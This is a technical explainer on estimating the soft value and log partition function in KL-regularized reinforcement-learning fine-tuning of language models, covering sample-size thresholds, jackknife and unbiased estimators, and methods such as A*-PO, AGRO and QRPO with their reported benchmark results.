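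χ² is also harder to measure than Z. Sanz-Alonso computes necessary sample sizes for a standard normal distribution and a copy of it shifted by m, which is the bell-curve example with m = 1/β. He estimates χ² by simulation with 10⁸ samples. For m = 3.5 this gives a requirement of about 10⁴, but the exact value χ² = exp(m²) − 1 puts it at about 170,000. The likely reason is that rewards near 2m = 7 decide χ² here, and if the simulation drew from the standard normal, 10⁸ samples would almost certainly have contained none. The KL figure in the same table, 217, comes from a closed formula and is correct.

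The two criteria sometimes agree. Li and colleagues study how often small noise, of level ε, pushes random systems past a threshold. Their baseline method samples from a distribution centred on the most likely way for the event to happen, then reweights the samples. Under both criteria, the number of samples required grows as 1/√ε, and for a flat event boundary the constants differ only by a factor of 2/e. The method's log weights have bounded variance, so there is no tail of enormous weights to make the two criteria differ. Direct sampling of the same events needs exponentially many samples as ε shrinks. In one example, reweighting 100,000 simulated paths produced an estimate for an event with probability 5 × 10⁻²⁰³. The impossible sample sizes in the table therefore result from drawing from the base model, and a better sampling distribution would have a different threshold.

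### What the estimate returns below the threshold

The estimate V̂ always lies between m − β log N and m, where m is the highest sampled reward. When N is far below the threshold, m is well below the rewards that contribute most to the average, so the upper limit makes the estimate too low.

With N = 10 in the bell-curve example, the highest reward averages 1.54 and β log N is 0.23, so V̂ averages between 1.3 and 1.5, while the soft value is 5. V̂ is usually near the lower end of its range because the best sample has nearly all the weight. The highest reward exceeds the second highest by 0.54 on average, and at β = 0.1 a gap of that size gives the best sample more than 200 times the weight of the second best.

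The spread of the estimates does not reveal their bias. The highest of ten normal rewards has a standard deviation of 0.59, and V̂ varies by about as much, but its bias is around −3.6, six times larger in magnitude. Someone who repeated the ten-sample estimate many times would see moderately consistent results, all of them far from 5. The leading-order formula for the bias, −βχ²/(2N), is useless here because it gives about −10⁴¹.

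Larger samples help, but slowly:

| N | Average highest reward | After subtracting β log N |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.31 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.55 |
| 10⁶ | 4.86 | 3.48 |
| 10⁹ | 6.09 | 4.02 |
| 10¹² | 7.11 | 4.35 |

The average estimate lies between the last two columns and, by Jensen's inequality, never exceeds 5. With 10¹² samples it is within 0.65 of the soft value, although this is billions of times fewer samples than exp(KL). This many samples give a very poor estimate of Z but a tolerable one of V, because the logarithm compresses even very large relative errors and β then scales them down.

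If every partial text gets the same number of samples, β log N is the same for all of them and cancels in comparisons. Comparing texts by V̂ then comes close to comparing them by the best reward in each sample.

Chatterjee and Diaconis looked for a way to detect this state from the sample. They prove that the estimated variance cannot do it. For any tolerance, there is one sample size, the same for every problem, at which the estimated variance falls below the tolerance with high probability. Since the sample size a problem needs can be arbitrarily large, a test based on the estimated variance must pass too early on some problems. They leave open whether normalized measures related to the effective sample size have the same flaw.

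They suggest instead repeating the sampling, averaging the largest weight's share of the total weight, and accepting N once this average falls below a limit such as 0.01. A small share is necessary for a good estimate, and they show that it is also sufficient for a class of physical systems. The ten-sample bell-curve estimate would fail this test.

They also give a case where the largest share of the total weight is small even though the sample is inadequate. The samples come from a uniform distribution over a great many points, while the target puts just over half its probability on one point and spreads the rest evenly. A sample far smaller than the number of points will almost always miss that one, so all N sampled weights are equal and the largest share is only 1/N.

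### The phase transition

In the limit of small β and large N, the gradual improvement in the table turns into two distinct regimes. Suárez, Silbey and Oppenheim (2011) describe these regimes for normally distributed work in *Phase transition in the Jarzynski estimator of free energy differences*, with formulas they credit to Palassini and Ritort.

A counting argument explains where the regimes come from. Among N samples from the bell curve, the number with a reward near x is roughly exp(log N − x²/2). This falls below one when x exceeds √(2 log N), so the sample effectively ends there. Each sample near x contributes exp(x/β), and the group as a whole adds about

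exp(log N − x²/2 + x/β)

to the sum. The exponent peaks at x = 1/β, the mean reward of the optimal policy. If the sample reaches that far, the peak supplies the sum and V̂ comes out at 1/(2β), the true soft value. If it doesn't, the largest contribution comes from the edge of the sample, and

V̂ ≈ √(2 log N) − β log N

The two regimes meet where √(2 log N) = 1/β, at N = exp(1/(2β²)). This is exp(KL) again. Relative to its value at N = 1, the bias below this point is

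(1 − √(log N / log N_c))²

where N_c is the critical sample size, and above it the bias is zero in the limit. The estimate does not jump at the transition. The bias reaches zero smoothly, and the abrupt change is in the curvature, as in what physicists call a second-order phase transition.

The same mathematics describes the random energy model, a simplified model of disordered magnets whose energy levels are independent random numbers. The sampled rewards correspond to the energy levels with the sign reversed, and β corresponds to the temperature. At high temperatures, very many levels contribute to the model's partition function. Below a critical temperature, the system freezes into the few lowest levels, just as a few top rewards determine the soft value estimate when β is small.

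The change is less sharp in real samples. In simulations, Suárez and colleagues find that it is gradual when the spread of the work values is small, and that some bias remains above the critical sample size. At β = 0.1, the limiting formula gives 1.92 for N = 10, noticeably more than the true average, and 4.67 for N = 10¹².

A second transition follows at exp(1/β²) measurements, which equals 1 + χ². Between the two transitions, the bias is negligible in the limit, but extreme samples still drive the fluctuations of the estimate. The fluctuations become approximately normal, so that ordinary error bars apply, only beyond the second transition. When the average dissipated work is ten times the temperature (β ≈ 0.22), the transitions come at about 22,000 and 485 million measurements.

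With a fixed budget of N samples, the smallest β for which they are enough is 1/√(2 log N), which is 0.47 for 10 samples, 0.27 for 1,000 and 0.16 for a billion. Suárez and colleagues found the same slow improvement in the sudden compression of an ideal gas. With a weak compressing force, going from 10 measurements to 10,000 raised the largest number of particles the method could handle from 76 to 304.

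## Sampling from the base model and correcting the bias

The bell-curve example needs enormous samples because its rewards range over many multiples of β. Much training on maths and code uses a pass/fail reward instead, and direct sampling is more reliable there. At β = 0.5, χ² is at most 1.4 whatever the success probability, so eight samples already put N above it. A smaller β raises that ceiling, but χ² stays below 1/p at every β, where p is the success probability, because the tilted distribution can at most put all its probability on the successes. If the base model solves a prompt 5% of the time, χ² never exceeds 19, and a few hundred samples give a good estimate of the soft value at any β.

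Direct sampling also has practical advantages. It runs in parallel and needs no training, which avoids the risk of a fitted model generalizing badly. The soft value of a prompt depends only on the base model and the reward, so it can be estimated once per prompt and reused throughout a training run.

### A*-PO

Brantley and colleagues built a training method, A*-PO, around that last property. It starts from the formula for the optimal policy. Taking logarithms of π⋆ = π_ref · exp(r/β)/Z and multiplying by β gives

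β log(π⋆(y)/π_ref(y)) = r(y) − V

The right-hand side is the optimal advantage, the amount by which a response's reward exceeds the soft value of its prompt. If V is known, training reduces to a regression that fits the model's log-probability ratio to r − V on every response.

Stage one computes V̂ for each training prompt from N base-model responses. In stage two, the current model generates one response per prompt, and gradient descent reduces the squared error

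(β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) − (r(y) − V̂))²

Standard methods also compare each reward with a baseline, but their baseline is the current model's average reward, which changes with every update. PPO trains a second network to predict it, and GRPO generates several responses per prompt to estimate it. A*-PO needs neither in stage two. In its experiments on 7,500 training questions from MATH, a set of high-school competition problems, stage one generates 60,000 responses and the 25 passes of stage two generate 187,500, so about a quarter of all responses are used to estimate the soft values.

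With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the whole A*-PO procedure took 11.0 hours on four H100 GPUs, against 20.5 for PPO and 20.2 for GRPO. Its accuracy on MATH500, a 500-problem test set, was 76.2%, against 74.4% for PPO and 73.2% for GRPO. With the two smaller models, A*-PO was about as accurate as the other methods. GRPO used only two responses per prompt in the MATH comparison, which is a small group for that method. On long reasoning problems, A*-PO took 49 hours, against 88 for PPO and 90 for GRPO, with nearly the same average accuracy.

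### The guarantee

The theorem for A*-PO limits the gap in expected reward between the optimal policy and the policies that training produces, averaged over T rounds. It assumes that the optimal policy is among those the model can represent and that the base model solves every prompt with probability at least v_ref. Up to a constant factor, and with probability at least 1 − δ, the gap is at most

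(D · Reg(T)/(Tβ²))^(1/4) + (D · C² log(1/δ)/(Tβ²))^(1/4) + (m² · D · log(|X|/δ)/N)^(1/4)

where m = min{exp(1/β) − 1, 1/v_ref}.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| T | number of training rounds |
| Reg(T) | total squared error over the T rounds, minus that of the best single policy in hindsight |
| D | decoupling coefficient: limits how far policies can be from optimal on their own responses when they fit well on one another's |
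| C | largest size of β log(π/π_ref) for any policy considered |
| \|X\| | number of training prompts |
| δ | allowed probability that the bound fails |
| N | base-model samples per prompt in stage one |

The first two terms shrink with more training, and only the third depends on the soft value estimates. Its m comes from the slope of the soft value as a function of the success probability:

dV/dp = β(exp(1/β) − 1)/(1 + p(exp(1/β) − 1))

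The slope is largest at p = 0, where it equals βm with m = exp(1/β) − 1, and it is always below β/p. Since the sampled success rate p̂ differs from p by about 1/√N, V̂ differs from V by about βm/√N. Going from squared error to KL divergence takes a square root, and going from KL divergence to reward takes another, which leaves N^(−1/4). Halving the third term therefore requires sixteen times as many samples.

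The step that yields 1/v_ref has a gap. By the mean value theorem, the error in V̂ equals the error in p̂ times the slope at some point between p̂ and p. That point can lie below v_ref, where the slope may be far steeper than β/v_ref. For example, if p = v_ref = 0.05 and β = 0.01, all eight samples fail two times in three. V̂ is then 0 and the true value is 0.97, but the inequality in the proof limits the error to 0.01. The argument works if every p̂ is at least half of its p and 2/v_ref replaces 1/v_ref. For 7,500 prompts, v_ref = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, a Chernoff bound guarantees this condition on p̂ at about 1,900 samples per prompt.

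The other quantity in the minimum, exp(1/β) − 1, avoids this problem because it limits the slope everywhere. At β = 0.5, the value in stage one, it is 6.4, which is the smaller of the two unless every prompt has a success probability above 16%. So at that β the sampling error is bounded even for prompts the base model never solves. The theorem is still far too loose to justify N = 8. If D = 1 and we ignore the unstated constant, the third term for the same 7,500 prompts is 2.8 at N = 8, although the reward cannot exceed 1. Reducing that term to 0.1 would take about five million samples per prompt.

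The bound that Brantley and colleagues prove for gradient descent on log-linear policies does not depend on N. In these policies, log-probabilities are linear in a fixed set of features up to a normalizing constant. An error in V̂ adds the same constant to every residual for a prompt. The expected gradient multiplies that constant by the average of ∇log π over the responses, which is zero when the responses come from the current policy. This cancellation does not require a log-linear policy. It holds for the first gradient step on any fresh batch, where V̂ affects only the noise in the gradient.

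Brantley and colleagues also offer the option of dropping every prompt on which all N samples fail. This removes the cases where the step in the proof goes most wrong, and in their runs with N = 8 it cut training time by 28% without hurting accuracy. But it also drops a prompt with a 5% success rate two times in three, although training could have improved it. Keeping such a prompt is also a problem, because with V̂ = 0 and β = 0.5, the regression target leaves every failure at its old probability and multiplies the probability of every success by 7.4. Those target probabilities add up to 1.32, so no model can meet them. In general they add up to Z/Ẑ, which exceeds one whenever the estimate is too low.

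### Frozen estimates and reused responses

The cancellation fails when the responses come from a model other than the current one. Cheng and colleagues' Cross-Behavior Policy Optimization uses nearly the same squared error as A*-PO, but trains on a growing store of responses from another model, the base model and all earlier versions of the model in training. The target for a response depends on its reward, its base-model probability and log Ẑ, not on which model wrote it, so old and new responses can share one loss. With a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the method averaged 44.6% accuracy on four maths benchmarks, compared with 42.2% for the usual supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning.

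Cheng and colleagues follow the 1/N bias of log Ẑ into the gradient. If the responses used for training are independent of those used for the estimate, the expected gradient is off by

2 · E[log Ẑ − log Z] · E[∇log π(y)]

where the second average runs over the stored responses. The gradient bias is therefore also of order 1/N. Over stored responses the average of ∇log π is generally not zero. An estimate that is too low raises the target of every stored response to the prompt, so training pushes up the probability of all of them, wrong answers included.

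A second error arises because the base-model responses that produce Ẑ also enter the training data. A success raises Ẑ for its own prompt and so lowers its own target, which adds another term of order 1/N. Computing each response's Ẑ from the other N − 1 responses removes this term but can cause a large error when successes are rare. Suppose one response out of 24 succeeds at β = 0.2. The shared estimate of log Z is 1.97, close to the true 2.12 for a success rate of 5%. For the one success, the leave-one-out estimate of log Z uses only the 23 failures and equals 0, so the target overstates that response's probability by a factor of more than eight.

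The main difficulty is the size of the constant in front of 1/N. For rewards between 0 and 1, the variance of exp(r/β) can reach (exp(1/β) − 1)²/4. If the success rates are unknown, the bound of Cheng and colleagues requires 27,000 samples at β = 0.2, and 600 million at β = 0.1, to guarantee a bias below 0.1 in log Ẑ. They also tried four ways of dividing a total of 40 responses per prompt between estimation and training, and the best used 24 for the estimate and 16 for training.

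### The jackknife

If the bias has a known dependence on N, two sample sizes are enough to cancel its largest part. Suppose that

E[V̂_N] = V + b₁/N + b₂/N² + …

where b₁ = −βχ²/2. The jackknife gets its second sample size for free by leaving out one continuation at a time:

1. Compute V̂ from all N continuations.
2. Remove the first continuation and recompute the estimate from the other N − 1. Put it back, remove the second, and so on, which gives N leave-one-out estimates.
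3. Average these to get V̄.
4. Report V̂_J = N · V̂ − (N − 1) · V̄.

The expectation of N · V̂ is NV + b₁ + b₂/N, and that of (N − 1) · V̄ is (N − 1)V + b₁ + b₂/(N − 1). Subtracting the second from the first removes the 1/N bias term and leaves V − b₂/(N(N − 1)), so the remaining bias is of order 1/N². The procedure generates no new text.

In the pass/fail example with a 5% success rate, β = 0.5 and N = 8, suppose one continuation succeeds. Then V̂ is 0.294. Leaving out the success gives 0, and leaving out any of the seven failures gives 0.324, so V̄ is 0.284 and the corrected estimate is 8 × 0.294 − 7 × 0.284, or 0.362. The correction has moved this estimate further from the true value of 0.139. When all eight continuations fail, which is the most common outcome, every leave-one-out estimate is 0 and so is the corrected one. The correction can therefore raise the average only by making the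 estimates from samples that contain successes overshoot by more.

This raises the variance. The table gives exact results over all possible samples of eight, again with a 5% success rate.

| | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| χ² | 1.1 | 19 |
| True soft value | 0.139 | 0.701 |
| Bias, plain estimate | −0.029 | −0.430 |
| Bias, jackknife | −0.007 | −0.257 |
| Standard deviation, plain estimate | 0.161 | 0.381 |
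| Standard deviation, jackknife | 0.189 | 0.632 |
| Root-mean-square error, plain estimate | 0.163 | 0.574 |
| Root-mean-square error, jackknife | 0.189 | 0.682 |

At β = 0.5, where N is well above χ², the jackknife removes three quarters of the bias. It still makes each individual estimate less accurate, because the added noise outweighs the bias removed. The correction helps when averaging many estimates. Over 7,500 such prompts, the noise in the mean falls to about 0.002, much less than the 0.022 of bias that the jackknife removes.

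At β = 0.1, where N is below χ² and the expansion fails, the jackknife removes only 40% of the bias and raises the standard deviation by two thirds. When one of eight sampled continuations succeeds, it returns 1.40, although the soft value cannot exceed 1.

The bell curve of rewards with β = 0.1 is worse still. There the best of ten samples carries nearly all the weight, so V̂ is close to the highest reward m minus β log 10. Working through the four steps with that approximation gives

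V̂_J ≈ m + 0.9 · (m − m₂) − 0.33

where m₂ is the second-highest reward. The jackknife extrapolates from the gap between the two best samples. This lifts the average estimate from about 1.3 to about 1.7, but the soft value is 5. The rewards near 10 that decide it are absent from the sample, and leaving out samples one at a time carries no information about them.

### Scalable Power Sampling

Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Power Sampling*, use the jackknife to steer generation without a reward function. Their target is the power distribution, which gives each text y a probability proportional to p(y)^α, where p is the base model and α is greater than 1. This is a tilted distribution whose reward is the text's log-probability, with β = 1/(α − 1). The importance weight of a continuation is therefore its probability under p raised to the power α − 1.

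Raising the probability of a whole text to a power differs from sampling each token at a low temperature, which raises each token's probability to a power separately. In their toy example, a model starts with PLAN (probability 0.4) or GUESS (0.6). After PLAN it gives the right answer 95% of the time, and after GUESS its answers split 55 to 45. With α = 4, low-temperature sampling chooses PLAN with probability 0.165. The power distribution chooses it with probability 0.55, because most of PLAN's probability goes to one text, while GUESS's is split between two.

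The exact probability of a next token a is proportional to p(a)^α · ζ(a), where ζ(a) is the average of p(continuation)^(α−1) over base-model continuations after a. Ji and colleagues estimate ζ(a) from M sampled continuations and normalize over the candidate tokens:

p̂(a) = p(a)^α · ζ̂(a) / Σ_b p(b)^α · ζ̂(b)

Each ζ̂ is unbiased, but a ratio of unbiased estimates is generally biased, here by order 1/M. The jackknife reduces this bias as before. If p̂₋ₛ(a) is the estimate computed without the s-th continuation of every candidate, the corrected probability is M · p̂(a) minus (M − 1) times the average of the p̂₋ₛ(a). The bias falls to order 1/M², so the number of continuations needed for a bias of ε falls from order 1/ε to order 1/√ε.

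These rates leave out constants, which an appendix derives for the worst case. The constant for the uncorrected estimate grows at least as fast as the vocabulary size raised to the power 2(α − 1) times the number of remaining tokens. Ji and colleagues call the assumption behind this bound unrealistic, and the bound is even looser than that suggests. Its smallest denominator comes from the case in which all continuations are equally likely, but in that case all the weights are equal and the estimate has no error. The constant may still be large. With α = 4, a difference of 1 in log-probability multiplies a weight by e³, about 20, so a few likely continuations can easily dominate.

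In practice, the method works on blocks of 192 tokens. It samples candidate blocks from the base model, keeps the eight most probable, and samples eight continuations of each, up to 192 tokens long. Each block added to the output therefore requires 64 continuations, or up to about 12,000 tokens of look-ahead. Because the continuations run in parallel, generation takes only about 2.5 to 3.5 times as long as ordinary sampling. An earlier method for the same target, which repeatedly rewrites parts of a text and accepts or rejects each change, took up to 2.5 minutes per prompt, compared with 0.22 minutes for this one.

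The shortcuts add errors that the jackknife does not correct. Keeping only eight candidates and looking only 192 tokens ahead both change the target. The block version also draws its candidates from the base model and weights them by p^α, but the correct importance weight is p^(α−1). It therefore sharpens the choice of block more than the power distribution does.

The table shows percent accuracy on MATH500, HumanEval (Python tasks) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions). Each cell gives the scores of the base model, the method without the jackknife, the method with it, and a version of the model trained on maths with GRPO.

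| Model | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.8 / 65.0 / 70.8 / 74.0 | 32.9 / 67.7 / 75.6 / 56.1 | 27.8 / 31.8 / 34.9 / 35.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.6 / 74.4 / 75.8 / 78.5 | 32.9 / 53.0 / 60.4 / 53.7 | 27.8 / 35.3 / 40.9 / 39.9 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 36.2 / 41.6 / 46.4 / 49.2 | 41.5 / 48.7 / 48.7 / 52.4 | 33.3 / 33.8 / 36.4 / 33.3 |

Most of the gain over the base model comes from the sampling method, and the jackknife adds 4.3 points on average. HumanEval has only 164 tasks and GPQA 198 questions, and each result comes from one random seed, so a difference of a few points in a single result could be chance. The overall pattern is less likely to be chance, since the jackknife improved eight of the nine results and lowered none. Majority voting over 16 answers takes less compute and is still competitive on maths, scoring 78.9% on MATH500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

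It is less clear that the smaller bias produces the gain. Suppose two candidates each get all their weight from a single continuation, at different positions in the two lists of eight. The jackknife then turns an estimate of 60% against 40% into 77.5% against 22.5%. This makes the choice greedier, which usually helps on these benchmarks, as the low-temperature results show. Comparing results with and without the jackknife therefore cannot separate the effect of smaller bias from that of greedier sampling.

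In the same situation, the correction makes any estimated probability below 0.32 negative. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that this can happen, but they call the necessary conditions rare and report seeing no negative probabilities. That is surprising, since the log-probabilities of 192-token continuations would ordinarily differ by more than 1. They suggest resampling the continuations responsible for any negative value, but this would discard the rare continuations with very large weights, which determine the average.

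### Removing the bias entirely

Any method that uses a fixed number of samples, including the jackknife, must leave some bias. With a pass/fail reward and probability p of passing, the expectation of any function of N outcomes is a polynomial in p of degree at most N. The soft value β log(1 + p(exp(1/β) − 1)) is not a polynomial in p, so no such function can be unbiased for every p. Making the sample size random avoids this limitation.

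The construction writes log Z as an infinite sum and estimates it from one randomly chosen term. For each level k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, draw 2^k continuations, take the logarithm of their average weight, and subtract the mean of the same quantity for the two halves of the sample. Call the result D_k. Its expectation is the amount by which doubling the sample from 2^(k−1) to 2^k raises the average estimate of log Z. Adding up all these expected gains, starting from the estimate based on one sample, gives log Z exactly. So choose a level K at random, with probability q_K, and report

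r/β + D_K/q_K

where r is the reward of one further continuation. Dividing by q_K makes up for the levels not chosen, and the expectation is exactly log Z.

The probabilities q_k have to balance the variance against the number of samples. Once 2^k is well above χ², the average of D_k² falls by a factor of four per level while the number of samples doubles. Choosing q_k proportional to 2^(−1.5k) keeps both the variance and the expected number of samples finite, and an estimate then uses 5.4 samples on average.

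A finite variance can still be very large. Below the threshold, D_k does not shrink, because each doubling has a fair chance of adding the first success. In the earlier example with a 5% success rate and β = 0.1, the soft value is 0.701, but this estimator returns 0 four times in five. If it draws level six, which happens about once in 280 attempts, and finds one success among the 64 samples, it returns at least 72. Its standard deviation is about 4.4. Reducing the standard error to 0.1 by averaging copies takes about 10,000 samples, whereas the ordinary biased estimate has a typical error of 0.014 with 1,000 samples.

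An unbiased estimate is worthwhile only where errors can average out. The gradient of the regression loss is linear in log Ẑ, so a fresh unbiased estimate at every step would make the expected gradient exact. But the methods described here estimate the value once per prompt and freeze it, so an estimate of 72 would remain in the target for the rest of the run.

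## Rewriting the training problem so that the average is not needed

The jackknife and the randomized estimator both use samples to estimate log Z. Training needs this value, but it is the same for every response to a prompt, so it does not affect which response is better. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025) argues that log Z is also too noisy to estimate at useful values of β. For normally distributed rewards and β = 0.1, the paper calculates that an estimate would require about 10⁴⁰ samples per prompt. The alternative is to change the training loss so that log Z either cancels or has a known value.

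### Subtracting two responses

In the equation behind A*-PO, β log(π⋆(y)/π_ref(y)) equals r(y) − V. Subtracting this equation for one response from the equation for another response to the same prompt removes V = β log Z:

r(y₁) − r(y₂) = β log(π⋆(y₁)/π_ref(y₁)) − β log(π⋆(y₂)/π_ref(y₂))

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), or DPO, applies this to pairs of responses that people have ranked. It uses the Bradley-Terry model, in which a person prefers y₁ to y₂ with probability σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Substituting the right-hand side for the reward difference, with the trained model π in place of π⋆, gives a loss that contains neither rewards nor log Z:

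−log σ(β log(π(y₁)/π_ref(y₁)) − β log(π(y₂)/π_ref(y₂)))

Here y₁ is the preferred response. Training needs only a fixed set of ranked pairs, with no reward model and no sampling.

A ranking does not record how much better one response is than another. *REBEL* (Gao, Chang and colleagues, 2024) keeps that information by fitting the difference in log-probability ratios to the difference in rewards with a squared error. If the fit is exact for every pair, then β log(π/π_ref) − r is the same number for all responses. Because the probabilities must add up to one, that number must be −β log Z, so π is the optimal policy and Z does not need to be estimated.

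The same cancellation works for larger groups. *GVPO* (2025) gives the general condition: log Z drops out of any weighted sum over a prompt's responses if the weights add up to zero. *GVPO++* (2026) extends this to on-policy distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher model's scores on the student's own responses.

Cancellation removes an error from the target but does not add rare high-reward responses to the training data. REBEL approaches these responses gradually by training in rounds, using the latest model as the reference for the next round. Matrenok and colleagues show that N exact rounds at β lead to the same policy as one round at β/N, because the exponents add. In the bell-curve example, five rounds at β = 0.5 reach the optimal policy for β = 0.1. Each round raises the mean reward by only 2, at a KL divergence of 2, whereas a single round would have to raise it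 by 10, at a divergence of 50.

### The variance loss

Tang, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm*, turn the cancellation into a loss for any number of responses. Their method, AGRO, uses the regularized reward

R(y) = r(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y))

For the optimal policy, the logarithm equals r(y)/β − log Z. The reward cancels, so every response, good or bad, has the same regularized reward R(y) = β log Z, which is the soft value V of the prompt. In the pass/fail example with a 5% success rate and β = 0.5, the optimal policy makes each success 5.6 times as likely as before, so its regularized reward is 1 − 0.5 · log 5.6 = 0.139. It makes each failure 0.76 times as likely, so a failure's regularized reward is 0 − 0.5 · log 0.76, also 0.139.

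The converse holds too, for the same reason as with REBEL: if R(y) is constant, the probabilities add up to one only if the constant is V. So a policy is optimal exactly when its regularized reward does not vary, and AGRO minimizes

L(π) = ½ Var[R(y)]

averaged over prompts. The responses can come from any distribution that gives every response a positive probability, such as the base model or an older version of the policy.

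This loss is closely related to the one in A*-PO, which is the mean squared distance of R(y) from a frozen estimate V̂. The mean squared distance from a constant is smallest when the constant is the mean, and it then equals the variance. AGRO therefore replaces V̂ with the group's mean regularized reward. At the start of training this is the mean reward, and it becomes the soft value only when training succeeds. The loss contains no exponential of a reward, so no single response can dominate the average. The expected squared difference in R between two independent responses from the same distribution is twice the variance, so REBEL's loss has the same minimum.

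The gradient of the variance loss is −β times the average of (R(y) − R̄) · ∇log π(y), where R̄ is the mean of R. For each response, AGRO estimates R̄ from the other responses in the group. When all responses come from the current policy, this gradient is proportional to that of the usual KL-regularized objective. The two gradients differ when the responses come from an earlier policy. In a small problem with exactly known probabilities, Tang and colleagues trained on base-model samples, and AGRO converged to the optimal policy while the standard regularized gradient did not. AGRO also did better than the standard gradient on fixed data from MATH, using an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and four responses per prompt. Tang and colleagues caution that learning from such data can still become unstable.

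They also test a version that samples from the current policy and whose gradient includes the policy's effect on which responses it samples. It raised test accuracy by 7%, against 4% for the standard gradient, averaged over two runs. Matrenok and colleagues advise against this extra term because it can push the model towards responses for which the equation is easy to satisfy. With a pass/fail reward and small β, for example, the variance starts close to p(1 − p), where p is the success rate, and shrinks as p moves towards either 0 or 1. For a prompt with a success rate below ½ − β, the full gradient at first makes correct answers rarer. The reported gain may therefore depend on prompts that the model already solves more often than not.

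### The lost level of reward

Adding the same amount to both rewards changes neither their difference nor the optimal policy, so with unlimited data, training on the difference loses nothing. With only a few responses per prompt, the level matters. Suppose β = 0.1, the soft value is 0.5, and two responses earn 0.9 and 0.7. Under the optimal policy, their log-probability ratios are +4 and +2. A difference loss requires only a gap of 2, so +1 and −1 also satisfy it, as do −5 and −7.

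Matrenok and colleagues point out that even when two responses are both better than what the model currently writes, a relative loss raises the probability of one and lowers that of the other. Training with relative losses often lowers both probabilities, and the lost probability goes to responses that nobody has scored. A loss on single responses determines the probability of each response, not just the difference between two, but it needs log Z. With only one response per prompt, log Z can't be cancelled by subtraction, and one option is to learn it along with the policy.

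### Quantile rewards

Matrenok and colleagues still compute the loss on single responses but change the reward. Their method, QRPO, works because Z = E[exp(r/β)] depends only on the distribution of the base model's rewards. If that distribution is known, Z follows from a one-dimensional integral. The distribution of raw rewards is unknown and varies by prompt, but their quantiles have the same known distribution for every prompt.

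The quantile reward of a response y is the probability that a fresh base-model response y′ does no better:

q(y) = P(r(y′) ≤ r(y)) = F(r(y))

where F is the cumulative distribution function of the base model's rewards for that prompt. A response at the median has q = 0.5, whatever its raw reward. If the rewards are continuous, q is uniform between 0 and 1 for responses from the base model. For any α in that range,

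P(q ≤ α) = P(r ≤ F⁻¹(α)) = F(F⁻¹(α)) = α

The partition function is then the same for every prompt:

Z = ∫₀¹ exp(t/β) dt = β(exp(1/β) − 1)

For β ≤ 0.1 the −1 is negligible, so β log Z ≈ 1 + β log β, and the loss is

(q(y) − 1 − β log β − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)))²

QRPO samples n reference responses from the base model before training and estimates q(y) as the fraction of them whose reward is at most r(y). The training responses can come from any source, including the reference set.

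Training initially raises a response's probability only if its quantile exceeds the soft value, 1 + β log β. This threshold is 0.77 at β = 0.1, so only the top 23% of base-model responses gain probability, and at β = 0.01 only the top 5% do. In one set of ranked pairs, the preferred responses had an average quantile of 0.91 and the others 0.45. At β = 0.1 the preferred responses gained probability and the others lost it, but at β between 0.0001 and 0.01 both groups lost it. With a small β, QRPO therefore also relies on probability moving to better responses that are not in the data. Matrenok and colleagues observed fast improvement followed by sharp degradation in such runs.

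### Noise in the quantile and in log Z

The estimated quantile is the mean of n yes-or-no outcomes, so it is unbiased and has standard deviation

√(q(1 − q)/n)

With ten references, the standard deviation of the estimated quantile is at most 0.16, whatever β is. For the soft-value estimate, β log Ẑ, Matrenok and colleagues use the leading-order standard deviation, β√(χ²/n), which is about 10²⁰ for the bell curve at β = 0.1 and n = 10. But as they note in deriving it, this formula holds only when n is much larger than χ², and their comparison uses n = 10. The true standard deviation of the ten-sample estimate is about 0.6. Relative to the spread of the rewards, that is about as noisy as the quantile estimate, because a uniform quantile has a standard deviation of 0.29. The quantile estimate's real advantage is that it is unbiased, whereas the ten-sample estimate of the soft value is too low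 by about 3.6 on average.

Most of this advantage comes from changing the reward, not from knowing Z exactly. For quantile rewards, 1 + χ² is about 1/(2β), or 5 at β = 0.1, compared with 2.7 × 10⁴³ for the original rewards. Even without the formula for Z, ten exact quantiles would give an estimate of β log Z with a standard deviation of roughly 0.06, which is less than the noise in a typical estimated quantile.

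The formula for Z is also exact only when the quantiles are exact. With a single reference, every estimated quantile is 0 or 1. At β = 0.0003, the loss then trains the model to multiply the probability of every response that matches or beats the reference by 1/β, or about 3,300. On average, half of the base model's responses match or beat the reference, so the target probabilities add up to roughly 1,700 instead of 1. Matrenok and colleagues obtained their best chat results on one dataset with these settings, so an exact Z cannot explain those results.

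### Experiments

The main comparison covers QRPO, DPO, REBEL and SimPO. SimPO is a variant of DPO that drops the base model and divides log-probabilities by response length. Matrenok and colleagues trained 225 models with each method, starting from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. They used two chat datasets, Magpie-Air (about 98,000 training prompts) and UltraFeedback (about 61,000). For each method, they tried nine combinations of learning rate and β and six ways of preparing the data, and they used a separate validation set to choose which model to report.

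The chat columns give the percentage of wins against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2, corrected for response length. The last column gives the average percentage of test cases that the Llama model passed on LeetCode programming problems.

| Method | Llama, Magpie-Air | Llama, UltraFeedback | Mistral, Magpie-Air | Mistral, UltraFeedback | LeetCode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 18.1 | 18.1 | 27.6 | 27.2 | 20.9 |
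| DPO | 47.7 | 39.4 | 42.1 | 38.8 | 30.2 |
| SimPO | 49.2 | 47.0 | 44.0 | 38.8 | 22.3 |
| REBEL | 46.3 | 39.5 | 40.7 | 31.5 | 26.1 |
| QRPO | 50.6 | 49.8 | 44.4 | 38.8 | 32.7 |

QRPO is first or tied for first in every column, but its lead over the next method is at most 2.8 points. Its LeetCode lead over DPO is weak evidence because it comes from half of the 228 test problems, and on the other half, used for validation, DPO scored 31.7 and QRPO 31.6. Matrenok and colleagues lacked the resources to repeat the training runs, so their error bars cover only the randomness of sampling from the finished models.

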